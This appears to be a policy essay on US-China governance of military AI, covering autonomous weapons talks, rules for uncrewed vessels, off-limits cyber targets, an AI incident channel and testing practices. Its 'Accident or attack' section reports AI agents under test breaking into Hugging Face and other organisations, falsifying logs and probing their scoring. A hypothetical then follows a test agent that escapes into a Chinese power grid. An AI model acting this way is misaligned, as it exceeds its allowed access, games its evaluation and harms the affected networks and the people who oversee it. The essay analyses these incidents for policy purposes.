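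China appeared more open than the United States to a new protocol. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, puts China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. The Americans hesitated over binding rules, though diplomats involved in the talks said the Americans had looked for a compromise while Russia obstructed. The American side also said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week. This is a second American account of the Shenzhen talks, in addition to Bessent's.

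China's openness to a treaty is limited evidence that it would accept strict limits. A protocol based on its own definition would barely constrain it, and any party can block a stronger one. As long as Russia and the United States resist, China can support a treaty without having to show which restrictions it would accept. China's *Working paper* (2025), written for an earlier meeting, called the convention's role "irreplaceable". The consensus rule gives both China and the United States a practical reason to prefer that forum.

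The two countries made a real concession in September by accepting common language on human judgment, but neither has accepted a limit on any weapon it is known to want.

### Three summits and the missing signatures

Governments have also met outside the convention, at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The summits produce voluntary documents that any state can sign.

The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action from The Hague in 2023. Only the United States endorsed the Blueprint for Action from Seoul in 2024, and neither endorsed Pathways to Action from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. RSIS (2026) notes that Pathways to Action was the first summit document without either country's support.

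A Reuters report in Dawn says China did not sign at either of the earlier summits, but it seems to confuse the two. It says states endorsed a "blueprint" at both, when only the Seoul summit produced one. The same report says 35 of the 85 countries in A Coruña signed on the day. The official list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45, still without the United States or China. More than 60 countries had signed in Seoul.

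The documents became more practical over time. The one from A Coruña contains 20 principles, including clear chains of command, robust testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that China's delegate there spoke of openness and mutual learning. It also relays a Beijing Daily article that attributed the American refusal to Washington's dislike of binding rules, but the document was not binding. Trump's push for faster military AI is a likelier reason, since Biden's administration had signed the earlier documents in 2023 and 2024.

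### Encounters at sea and in the air

The two militaries have had more practice with rules about how ships and aircraft behave than with bans on kinds of weapons. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, their officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. A 2014 memorandum sets rules for encounters between them and refers to the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary code that western Pacific navies adopted the same year. All of these rely on the ordinary international regulations for preventing collisions, which set out which ship must give way, and on standard signals and radio frequencies.

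Rules for encounters have a mixed record. CNAS reports that Chinese warships have come dangerously close to American ones on several occasions despite the memorandum. The Soviet navy also pushed against American ships in the 1980s, more than a decade after the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. That agreement still made collisions and near misses rarer and less severe. Such rules help captains avoid unwanted clashes but cannot restrain a government that is seeking one.

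The existing rules for encounters do not clearly cover uncrewed ships. They cover some uncrewed aircraft, but their drafters did not have fully autonomous ones in mind. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and collided with it, causing it to crash. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* argues that dumping fuel on the drone and flying in front of it would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had been crewed.

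The attacker also takes a smaller risk, because sinking a drone kills nobody. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while the drone's mother ship was nearby, and China returned it five days later. China would be very unlikely to have done the same to a boat with sailors on board. A navy may even provoke a drone to learn how its software or remote operators react.

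A ship's crew can explain its movements by radio. When an autonomous vessel turns suddenly, the captain of another ship cannot tell whether an admiral ordered the turn, the software made a mistake or someone hacked the vessel. If the vessel has lost its communications link, its own commanders may not know either, and they cannot call it back.

### The autonomous incidents agreement

In a report for CNAS (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would give uncrewed systems rules of the road, as the Incidents at Sea Agreement did for warships. Countries would tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and their officers could consult during an incident, perhaps over a hotline. The agreement would not need to be legally binding.

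Its main advantage is that outsiders can watch how a vessel behaves, although they cannot inspect its code. Horowitz and Scharre also wanted rules that each side would follow out of self-interest. For example, if every country programmed its autonomous ships to fire only if fired upon, no country would gain by shooting first unless it wanted a fight.

They considered marking uncrewed systems with lights, paint, flags or radio broadcasts that signal how autonomous they are. Such markings are easy to fake, and "levels of autonomy" are hard to define for a vessel that switches between modes. Operators have sometimes misunderstood even their own systems, so a foreign captain could easily misread one. They also suggested making some areas off-limits to autonomous systems. This would help most in disputed water, but it would also be hardest there, because a country that keeps its vessels out may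 seem to weaken its claim.

The later CNAS report on uncrewed systems bases its recommendations on what each side can check. A navy can see a vessel's position, speed, lights and broadcasts, and sometimes whether it is armed, but not whether a person is steering it remotely or at what distance it would open fire. The report recommends shared radio frequencies, a signal for loss of control, and a promise not to blind each other's navigation sensors. It also recommends keeping nuclear weapons off uncrewed vessels and aircraft. Either side could suspend the measures at any time, except for the nuclear promise.

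The idea has drawn some interest in China. Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, argued in February 2020 for measures of this kind, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. Horowitz returned to the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and suggested it could build on the two countries' existing maritime talks. But hardly anyone has worked on the details. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop on the subject that followed a $100,000 grant from one of its funds. One participant thought people had spent more hours on the question that day than in all the time before.

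### An encounter under both sets of rules

Suppose an unarmed, uncrewed American survey vessel, 40 metres long, is mapping the seabed near a reef that China claims. A Chinese frigate comes within 500 metres and calls it by radio. The vessel then loses its satellite link. Its software detects a fishing boat ahead and steers the vessel straight across the frigate's bow to avoid it.

Under the existing rules, the frigate's captain gets no answer to his call. He may be able to work out from the collision regulations which ship should have given way, but not why the vessel turned. He has perhaps a minute to respond. He might open fire because he takes the turn for an attempt to ram his ship, or haul the vessel aboard because he thinks it is adrift. American officers on shore know only that they have lost the link to the vessel. If it then disappears, they have to guess whether China jammed it,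 sank it or took it.

With an incidents agreement, the United States would have announced that an uncrewed vessel would be working in the area. The vessel would show an agreed light and broadcast its identity and the frequency of its control station. Both sides might also have agreed on a minimum distance, say 1,000 metres, which each could measure by radar. When the link failed, the vessel would switch to the signal for lost control and slow down. It would still turn away from the fishing boat, but the frigate would have room to react, and its captain could ask the control station what had happened.

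The agreement would not settle who has rights near the reef. China would probably protest the survey and might refuse an advance notice that seemed to accept it. The captain could also come closer on purpose, to study the software or seize the vessel. But the American side would have a radar track showing that he had broken the distance rule, and he could not easily claim to have mistaken the vessel for an attacker.

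The result would be less reassuring if the vessel carried missiles. The frigate's crew could see whether the launchers were closed, but could not check whether the software would launch a missile. An agreement could require armed vessels to keep a greater distance or stay out of the area.

### Which option is more promising

China's ban would not require either side to give up a weapon it wants. The encounter rules would require small concessions. China would lose some freedom to crowd or seize American drones near its coast, and the United States would have to announce some of its missions there. These concessions are a reason to expect hard bargaining, but they also mean the rules would change what the two navies do.

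A ban and encounter rules would each require both sides to classify systems the same way. If a ban used China's definition, they would agree about most weapons, but only because almost none meet it. A broader ban would bring back the dispute over what counts as human control. Encounter rules would depend on whether a ship has anyone on board, which is much simpler to settle, and would apply equally to remotely piloted and autonomous vessels. Loitering munitions would be the hard case, since they resemble both aircraft and missiles.

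Breaches of encounter rules would be easier to detect than breaches of a narrow ban. Ships and aircraft can record an unsafe approach on radar and video, but nobody can see from outside whether a weapon learns or obeys a stop command. The two governments would still argue about who caused an unsafe approach, as they do now with crewed ships.

To check a ban, inspectors would have to study the weapon's software and communications. Encounter rules would reveal far less, but a rival would know which shared frequency to jam, so the control station would need a separate channel for steering the vessel.

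The encounter rules do better than the narrow ban on everything except the immediate burden. They would not stop a deliberate attack by autonomous weapons, and they might fail in a serious crisis. War on the Rocks reports that in scenario exercises such measures could prove ineffective in a crisis, when a government may want to shoot down a drone as a warning that kills nobody. The rules are most useful before a crisis, when ships meet every week and neither side wants a fight.

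China tends to want trust before it accepts verification, and it has treated military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour. Adding to the 2014 memorandum would suit it better than a new inspection scheme. While the Geneva conference was debating wording, officials from both countries were in Shanghai discussing unsafe encounters, and they could discuss uncrewed vessels next. If Beijing refused, the United States could announce how its own uncrewed ships would behave. Horowitz and Scharre compared this to a driver who says he will keep to the right and suggests that others do the same.

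## AI attacks on nuclear command networks and civilian infrastructure

Rules for encounters with uncrewed ships would be hard to apply to programs inside computer networks. A navy can track a ship by radar, but a program leaves only digital traces, which the victim may not find for months. Some experts have instead looked for targets that neither country should attack with AI.

### Which targets might be off limits

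The idea of off-limits targets came up early in the unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the first three rounds, starting in October 2019. Zheng reported in *China-US relations* that the participants discussed off-limits targets and data for AI weapons, but her article does not list any.

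Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, written shortly before the official talks of 2024, suggested that the two governments discuss AI-enabled threats to hospitals, dams, water treatment plants, electrical grids and air traffic control. It called these areas of "mutual vulnerability" but did not propose a ban. In 2017, Tim Maurer, Ariel Levite and George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment proposed that states promise not to corrupt the data that banks and markets depend on.

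Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, has suggested that the two governments "define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think this asks too much for now and want technical experts to build some trust first. They also point out that both governments already wanted the policy in the Lima statement on nuclear launch and negotiated only when and how to announce it. A promise to rule out certain targets could work the same way, with each government announcing its own policy on the same day.

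Such a promise should cover any cyber attack on the listed targets, whether or not the attacker used AI. A hospital that loses its patient records usually cannot tell whether a person or a program broke in, and many attackers now use both. If the promise covered only AI-enabled attacks, an accused government could easily claim that no AI was involved. AI does make the promise more urgent, because agents can attack more networks at once and can enter networks nobody told them to attack.

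### Why spying on nuclear command can look like a first strike

Suppose an American agency plants code in the network that carries orders to Chinese missile brigades, to learn when those brigades go on alert, and Chinese engineers find it. Code that can read messages can often delete or delay them too, so the engineers cannot tell from the code whether its owner intends to spy on the orders or disrupt them.

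A country planning to destroy China's missiles in a surprise attack would want to cut the missiles' communications first. China's leaders would have to consider that possibility, especially in a crisis and given that China has far fewer warheads than the United States. They might move mobile launchers out of their bases or let officers launch without further orders if contact with Beijing failed. American satellites would detect the launchers moving, and Washington might conclude that China was preparing to attack.

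Each country also uses some of its satellites, radars and bases for both nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment warned in 2018 that an attack meant to weaken conventional forces could therefore damage nuclear ones, and that the damage could look deliberate. An AI agent adds to this risk because an officer might send it into a supply network, and it might use a shared password to enter a nuclear one without anyone noticing.

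If the two countries promised only not to attack nuclear command networks, they could still spy on them, so the promise would not prevent this crisis. A promise not to enter the networks at all would address it, but each side would lose valuable intelligence, which can reassure as well as alarm. For example, an American president who can see that China's missiles are not on alert has less reason to fear a surprise attack.

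Defining the protected networks would also be difficult. With a complete list, the rival would know where to look. If the promise covered every network that nuclear and conventional forces share, each military could shelter its conventional forces by routing their messages through the nuclear system. The two governments could start by promising not to attack only the links that carry launch orders, without naming those links. Warning satellites would remain unprotected, which is dangerous because they serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

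Neither country could easily tell that the other had broken a promise until it found an intruder in its networks, but intrusions would be just as hard to detect without a promise. As with the Lima statement, the practical benefit would come inside each government, where officials could cite the promise to argue against a risky operation.

### Power, hospitals and finance

In 2015 a group of experts from twenty governments, including the United States and China, agreed at the United Nations on voluntary norms for cyberspace. Under one of these norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in violation of international law. The norm has not kept either country's hackers out of infrastructure networks.

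In February 2024 American agencies and several allies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications systems, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis or war, because the networks held little worth spying on. China denies this. If the agencies are right, a promise not to attack the power grid would require China to give up an option it has spent years building. The United States has not said publicly which Chinese networks it would attack in a war.

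Hospitals would be easier to rule out as targets, because the law of war already protects them and an army gains almost nothing by shutting one down. Finance is also a reasonable candidate if the promise covers only corrupting data. Neither government would give up sanctions or spying on banks, but if nobody could trust a large bank's records, the damage would soon reach the attacker's own economy.

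Electricity is the hardest case because the same grid can supply a hospital and a naval base. The two countries could agree not to disrupt power in peacetime and leave wartime attacks to existing law. But an operator that found Chinese or American code in its network still could not tell whether the code was meant for use in peacetime, which would break the agreement, or only in war.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial theft

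The United States and China have once before promised to limit how they use a digital tool. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping said that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. A Chinese agency could steal the plans of an American fighter aircraft for China's air force without breaking the promise, but would break it by passing them to a Chinese airliner manufacturer.

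The best-known count of intrusions comes from *Red Line Drawn*, a report the American security company FireEye published in June 2016. FireEye studied 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups it believed to be based in China. It counted about 60 in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016.

That fall is large, but much of it came before the pledge. FireEye dated the decline from the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with hacking companies, which showed that Washington could identify individual hackers. Xi was also reorganising the army and cracking down on corruption, and some of the officers who hacked companies may have been stealing for private customers. In 2015 Washington also threatened sanctions. The pledge may mostly have confirmed a change that these pressures had already begun.

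The hackers may also have become better at hiding. FireEye could count only what it detected, and it noted that the remaining operations were more focused. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported hacking attempts against seven technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the pledge, starting the next day. Still, American intelligence officials, who had access to more than the companies' data, wrote in early 2018 that Chinese cyber activity remained well below its level before September 2015. The fall was probably real, though nobody can say how much of it the pledge caused.

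The pledge then broke down during the trade war. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the pledge's limits. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies, and officials said the campaign violated the pledge. China denied the charges. Neither government formally withdrew from it.

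The 2015 pledge was useful for perhaps two or three years, a respectable result for a short text with no provision for inspectors. But it was easier to monitor and enforce than a pledge on nuclear command would be. Private security companies examined the victims' networks and published what they found, and Washington could punish violations with indictments and sanctions. No outside company publishes counts of break-ins at missile bases. A pledge about targets would be easier to check in one respect, because investigators can usually establish which network an intruder entered, whereas under the 2015 pledge they had to guess who would profit from a stolen file.

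### The incident channel of September 2026

The US and China have agreed on a way to talk about AI incidents, but not on what either should refrain from doing. Bessent's New York proposal of 20 September covered only incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent described the proposal as communication, not a treaty, and his delegation kept chip export controls out of the talks.

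Both governments announced the channel after the summit that week, each in a single sentence. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls it "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to "AI-related incidents". Neither sentence includes Bessent's national security threshold. China's wording could easily cover a criminal who used a chatbot to write a fraudulent email.

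On 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the US and China to warn each other of serious incidents, within a dialogue meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Neither government seems to have explained these points since, so it is unclear whether anyone could use the channel today.

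Experts have suggested different triggers. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This would give early warning, but it could produce so many notices that nobody would read them carefully. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. His threshold would keep calls few, but the first would come after the harm had begun.

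Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She also said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. In the first hours, neither government may know whether the incident was an accident or an attack, so her distinction is more useful once investigators have finished.

Liu Chong, a Chinese expert, has suggested "response levels". For example, an agent's entry into an ordinary website might call for a written notice within a day, and its entry into a power or hospital network for a telephone call within an hour. Officials would report any entry into nuclear command directly to the leaders' offices. They could then choose a level based on the network involved, without first determining intent.

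However, Washington can only report what it knows. Triolo said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Since November 2025, Chinese operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious cyber incident. A California law gives developers of advanced models up to 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and a break-in that injures nobody may not count as a critical safety incident. Washington could therefore find out two weeks after Beijing that an American AI agent was in China's grid.

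At a Brookings event described in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan recommended "selective sharing", beginning with limited and even public information about incidents. This would not help in an emergency, but it would let the two sides practise sharing information about incidents that no longer endanger anyone.

### Accident or attack

The 2026 break-ins by AI agents would be suitable practice cases. The agents that entered Hugging Face in July falsified logs, as a spy would. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the break-in and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was being scored. An investigator who looked only at Hugging Face's computers would not have guessed this.

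OpenAI, which ran the agents, did not know at first either. According to its technical report of August 2026, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If Beijing had asked Washington on 14 July whether an American program had carried out the attack, an honest official would have said he had no evidence that one had.

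Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) mentions similar reports from other developers, including Anthropic, which disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. In these cases the developer eventually explained what had happened, but a government that finds an intruder in its power grid cannot wait months for an explanation.

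### An agent in a Chinese power grid

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent finds software flaws. A set-up mistake gives the agent internet access. At 2 a.m. in Beijing (1 p.m. the previous day in Washington), it enters a Chinese grid operator's network.

| Hour | In China | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent gets in through a flaw in a supplier's maintenance software. | The company's staff believe the agent is in a sealed test environment. |
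| 1 | It copies passwords, opens two new accounts and reaches a computer that controls substations. An alarm goes off. | Nobody notices. |
| 2 | An engineer sees a connection from an American server and unplugs the computer. Two substations shut down, and 40,000 homes lose power. | Nobody notices. |
| 3 | The operator tells the authorities that an American intruder has reached its control systems. | Nobody notices. |
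| 4 | A Chinese duty officer asks Washington through the channel whether it is responsible. | An American duty officer says that he is checking and will call back within two hours. He asks the intelligence agencies, the military and the large AI companies. |
| 6 | Engineers have found one of the new accounts. Some officials want to retaliate. | The company recognises the server's address and stops the agent. The American officer calls back. |

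The engineer caused the blackout while defending the grid, but officials in Beijing so far know only about an American server, stolen passwords and homes without power.

The American officer should claim very little in his first reply. If he denies responsibility at hour 4 and has to admit it at hour 6, Beijing will doubt everything he says afterwards. He also needs access to people who know about secret operations. The dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so the call might reach a Treasury official, who could deny an operation because nobody had told him about it.

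In his second call, he should name the company and say when the agent entered, what it copied, which accounts it opened and when the company stopped it. He should also say whether other copies are still running and how to remove whatever the agent left behind.

Beijing should test the American's story by looking for information that an attacker would have wanted to hide, rather than relying on how sincere he sounds. The Chinese engineers have found one new account, and he tells them about the second. By telling them, the United States gives up a secret way into their grid, and they can check the claim within minutes. They can also check whether the agent's activity stopped at the minute he gave. If the same agent entered a Brazilian university and a Canadian shop that afternoon, records from both would also support his story, because an attack on China's grid would not need either.

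Being honest about the flaw in the maintenance software could hurt Washington, because American intelligence might be using the same flaw elsewhere and China could close it or use it once it was explained. Triolo warned that how long the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The officer could give the account names and times first and leave the flaw to the software's supplier, which could repair it for every customer.

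This scenario is optimistic because the company found its agent two hours after officials asked, whereas OpenAI needed four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. The evidence would also persuade fewer people in Beijing if American warships were gathering near Taiwan that night.

### Disguising an attack as an accident

A government could also deliberately attack the grid and then use the channel to blame a runaway agent. It could rent servers through an AI company and prepare false test records. The real accidents of 2026 have made this excuse more believable than it would have been a few years ago.

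Claiming that an attack was an accident would help the attacker less than it seems, however. An attacker that wants to stay in a network cannot reveal its presence, so the claim would help only after the victim had noticed the attack. The attacker would then have to disclose its remaining ways in, or risk the victim finding one it had not mentioned. Hardly anyone would believe the same claim after a second attack on the same grid.

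A government might still think a single blackout at the start of a war was worth lying about. The two governments should therefore agree that explaining the cause does not excuse the damage. Whatever the cause, the country the agent came from would have to stop it, help with repairs and investigate the company. The victim would remain free to respond and to keep its forces on guard, and would gain some time and information before deciding what to do. This rule would also give honest governments a reason to supervise their companies.

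### Calls that nobody answered

The channel will not help if nobody answers, as has happened before between Washington and Beijing. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, Chinese officials did not answer the American embassy's calls for hours. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said that American hotline calls to China had rung for hours in an empty room.

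On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The telephone line worked, but China refused in protest, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Chinese officials have also been wary of crisis lines because such lines could make American patrols near China's coast safer and so encourage more of them. In other cases, the officer on duty may not have had permission to speak until the party leadership had decided what to say.

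General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, did get through to his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021, when intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Milley told him that none was coming. These calls show that China will listen to reassurance, but the two men had met before and were not arguing about an incident such as a collision or a downed balloon.

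The AI channel could avoid part of the problem by accepting written messages that need no reply. A duty officer in Beijing could pass a list of stolen accounts to the grid operator without asking anyone what China's position was. The two sides should also use the line when nothing is wrong, as American and Soviet operators did with theirs, testing it every hour, often by sending each other passages of literature.

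## Testing practices drafted by American and Chinese experts

Testing can find faults before they cause an incident, while an incident channel helps only afterward. In December 2024, American and Chinese experts, working with colleagues from India and Europe, finished a detailed, nonbinding white paper that lists 22 agreed practices for testing military AI.

### How the experts wrote it

The paper took nearly two years of discussion and redrafting, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). The talks were unofficial and separate from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. The participants were academics and former officials with backgrounds in the armed forces, diplomacy, intelligence, computer science, business and law. They wanted to find out whether experts from rival countries could agree on how to test weapons that depend heavily on AI.

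INHR, which published the full text, has run talks of this kind since 2018. Its announcement for an event in Geneva, *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), names several people who have taken part, including a retired associate professor from China's National Defense University, an Indian lieutenant general and an expert from the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy. They may not all have worked on this paper.

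A former senior American official described the talks anonymously in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, published in May 2024. The article does not name the group, but its subject and timing match the white paper. According to the official, the Chinese participants preferred to start from broad principles, while the Americans wanted details and made their case with a role-play. In it, one imaginary country's weapon hits another's aircraft and kills the pilot, and the first country says its algorithm went wrong. The players soon realised nobody would believe this unless the country had worked hard on safety standards and openness beforehand. The official called the exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese".

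### What the practices ask of a tester

The full list is called *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, where TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Ten practices deal with design and five with deployment, and these are mostly for the people who build and test military AI. The last seven, on standards, incidents and confidence-building, are for governments. Many of the practices are general, so it helps to apply them to an example, such as software that distinguishes landing ships from ferries in drone video.

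The testers would need data from conditions as close as possible to real use. Pictures of an enemy's landing ships in bad weather are scarce, and the enemy will try to keep them that way, so testers may have to add artificial ones. They should record where each picture came from and who has handled it, because someone could insert altered ones. They should also keep collecting and checking data once the software is in service.

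Testing should start with the design and end only when the military retires the system. A navy that moved the software from the Baltic to the Taiwan Strait would have to test it again, since the ferries there look different. Updates would also need testing, and the units that use the software should know their part in installing them. Software that keeps learning in service is harder to test, because it can change in ways that no one has tested. The experts want special care taken with lethal weapons that use such software.

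Testers should also try to make the system fail by showing it unusual ships in harsh conditions, and check that it can shut down safely or return to an earlier version. If they rely on simulation, they should explain how they checked it, especially where they expect an enemy to deceive the system. Red teams should challenge the reasoning behind the design as well. They might ask whether it makes sense to look for landing ships if the enemy can put its tanks on ferries.

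Several practices require testers to examine the drone, the radio link, any older equipment and the operator as well as the software. Testers must find out whether people can supervise the system under operational conditions. For a planning program like the one that gave a brigade commander eight seconds to approve a strike, a tester could mix some wrong recommendations in with the correct ones and count how many the officers catch. The results should then reach commanders and civilian leaders. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, 2024), a summary of a panel at the Seoul summit, also treats communication with users and decision-makers as key.

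Lawyers need the tests to measure particular errors, such as how often the software mistakes a ferry for a landing ship. That error matters far more under the law of war than missing a landing ship, and lawyers cannot work out its frequency from an average accuracy of 98 percent. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, argues that testing can help the American military use AI in line with that law.

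For the worst errors, especially in strategic command and control, testers should write down in advance what could happen and how they would prevent, detect and correct it. Under a separate practice for large language models, errors in critical decision support and weapon control must stay within "negligible limits". Testers must specify those limits, and the paper does not suggest a number.

Most of the practices for governments are looser. Governments should "consider" setting standards for investigating serious incidents, including which incidents to investigate, whether foreigners may take part and how much to disclose. The former official thought these standards could be one of the most useful parts of the work. Neither country is likely to let the other's investigators examine its weapons, but each could promise to find the cause of an accident and keep the weapon out of service until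 it had fixed the fault.

The experts also recommend that governments publish parts of their testing procedures as far as security allows, train people in testing, and draw on civilian standards. They leave governments to decide what role the United Nations should have and whether any practice should become binding. The last practice is that, until states have more experience, they should be cautious with systems whose effects they do not yet understand.

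### What 3,000 trials prove

Without a number, each side can decide for itself what "negligible" means. The former official recalled that a Chinese participant once proposed a "75% safety level" and, when the Americans objected to a 25 percent risk of an accident, asked whether that meant "one dead American". The participant may have been joking. By simple statistics, a tester would need to do very little to meet a 75 percent standard.

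If a system fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance drops to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the system would have a 5 percent chance of passing them all. After one failure, the tester would need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure, while showing the "75% safety level" would take 11.

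Software can process 3,000 stored pictures very quickly, but 3,000 trials with real drones and operators would take 150 days at 20 a day. Any update to the software could change how it behaves, so in principle the trials would have to start again.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. Suppose the software always fails when a landing ship carries a tarpaulin with a certain striped pattern, which appears in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary pictures. A test with 3,000 pictures would miss the fault about three times in four. The testers would then report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and for ordinary pictures they would be right. But an enemy who discovered the fault would put striped tarpaulins on all its landing ships, and the software would fail every time.

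More trials under the old conditions would not help, because the enemy chooses the new conditions. Red teams can look for such faults, and testers can repeat the trials with jamming, smoke and disguises, but they will not think of everything an enemy might try. A failure rate is therefore meaningful only with a list of the conditions under which testers measured it.

### The Pentagon's rules and its smaller testing office

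The Pentagon issued a manual on the same subject, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in the same month as the white paper. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does.

Much of the manual matches the experts' list. It requires test data that the developers never see, so that they cannot tune the software to pass. The data must include situations unlike those in training and allow for faulty inputs. Testers must examine the model together with its operators and the rest of the system, and keep testing after it enters service. American participants had spoken to Pentagon officials about their work, but the overlap does not prove that the talks influenced the manual, since engineers would probably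 have arrived at many of the same rules anyway.

The main gap is newer kinds of AI. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until testing procedures for them mature, so it would not apply to a chatbot like the one behind the false report about the Chinese ship. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, from the Federation of American Scientists, says the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for AI with open-ended uses.

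In February 2025, the Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers tests that engineers run while building a system. In September, it published another guidebook, on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025).

Between the two guidebooks, Hegseth cut back the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing. In a memo of 27 May 2025, he ordered it to drop "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and end all contractor support within seven days. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).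 Some press reports put the original number at 126.

The Army, Navy and other services still test weapons with their own teams, but the cuts weakened the outside check on those teams. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, although some left the list because their tests were complete or the Pentagon had cancelled them. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know.

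One of those fields was electronic warfare, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). This gap is serious for AI weapons because jamming is one of the most obvious ways an enemy can change the conditions. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route, according to the same report. The auditors warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify a case where this had happened.

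In June 2026 the office was analysing its staffing and workload at Congress's request. GAO has separately urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier, test repeatedly and keep asking users for their views, much as the white paper does. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations in GAO's audit and partly accepted five. Work on responsible AI has also lagged. According to The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026), the department had not finished 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan by April 2026, and officials said they were unlikely to fill vacancies during a reorganisation.

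### What is known about testing in China

China does not appear to have published a counterpart to the Pentagon's manual, and many of its national military standards, known as GJB, are not public. American officials may know more from intelligence, though CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* says the United States knows "very little" about how robust Chinese testing is.

The best public evidence comes from Chinese specialists writing for each other. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on 59 that discuss obstacles. People with ties to the People's Liberation Army wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. These writers seemed worried that the army's standards, testing and evaluation were not robust enough. They also described problems with collecting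 and managing military data, without which realistic tests are hard to run. Many had misgivings about using untrustworthy AI in war, including that it could kill civilians, hit their own forces or escalate a conflict.

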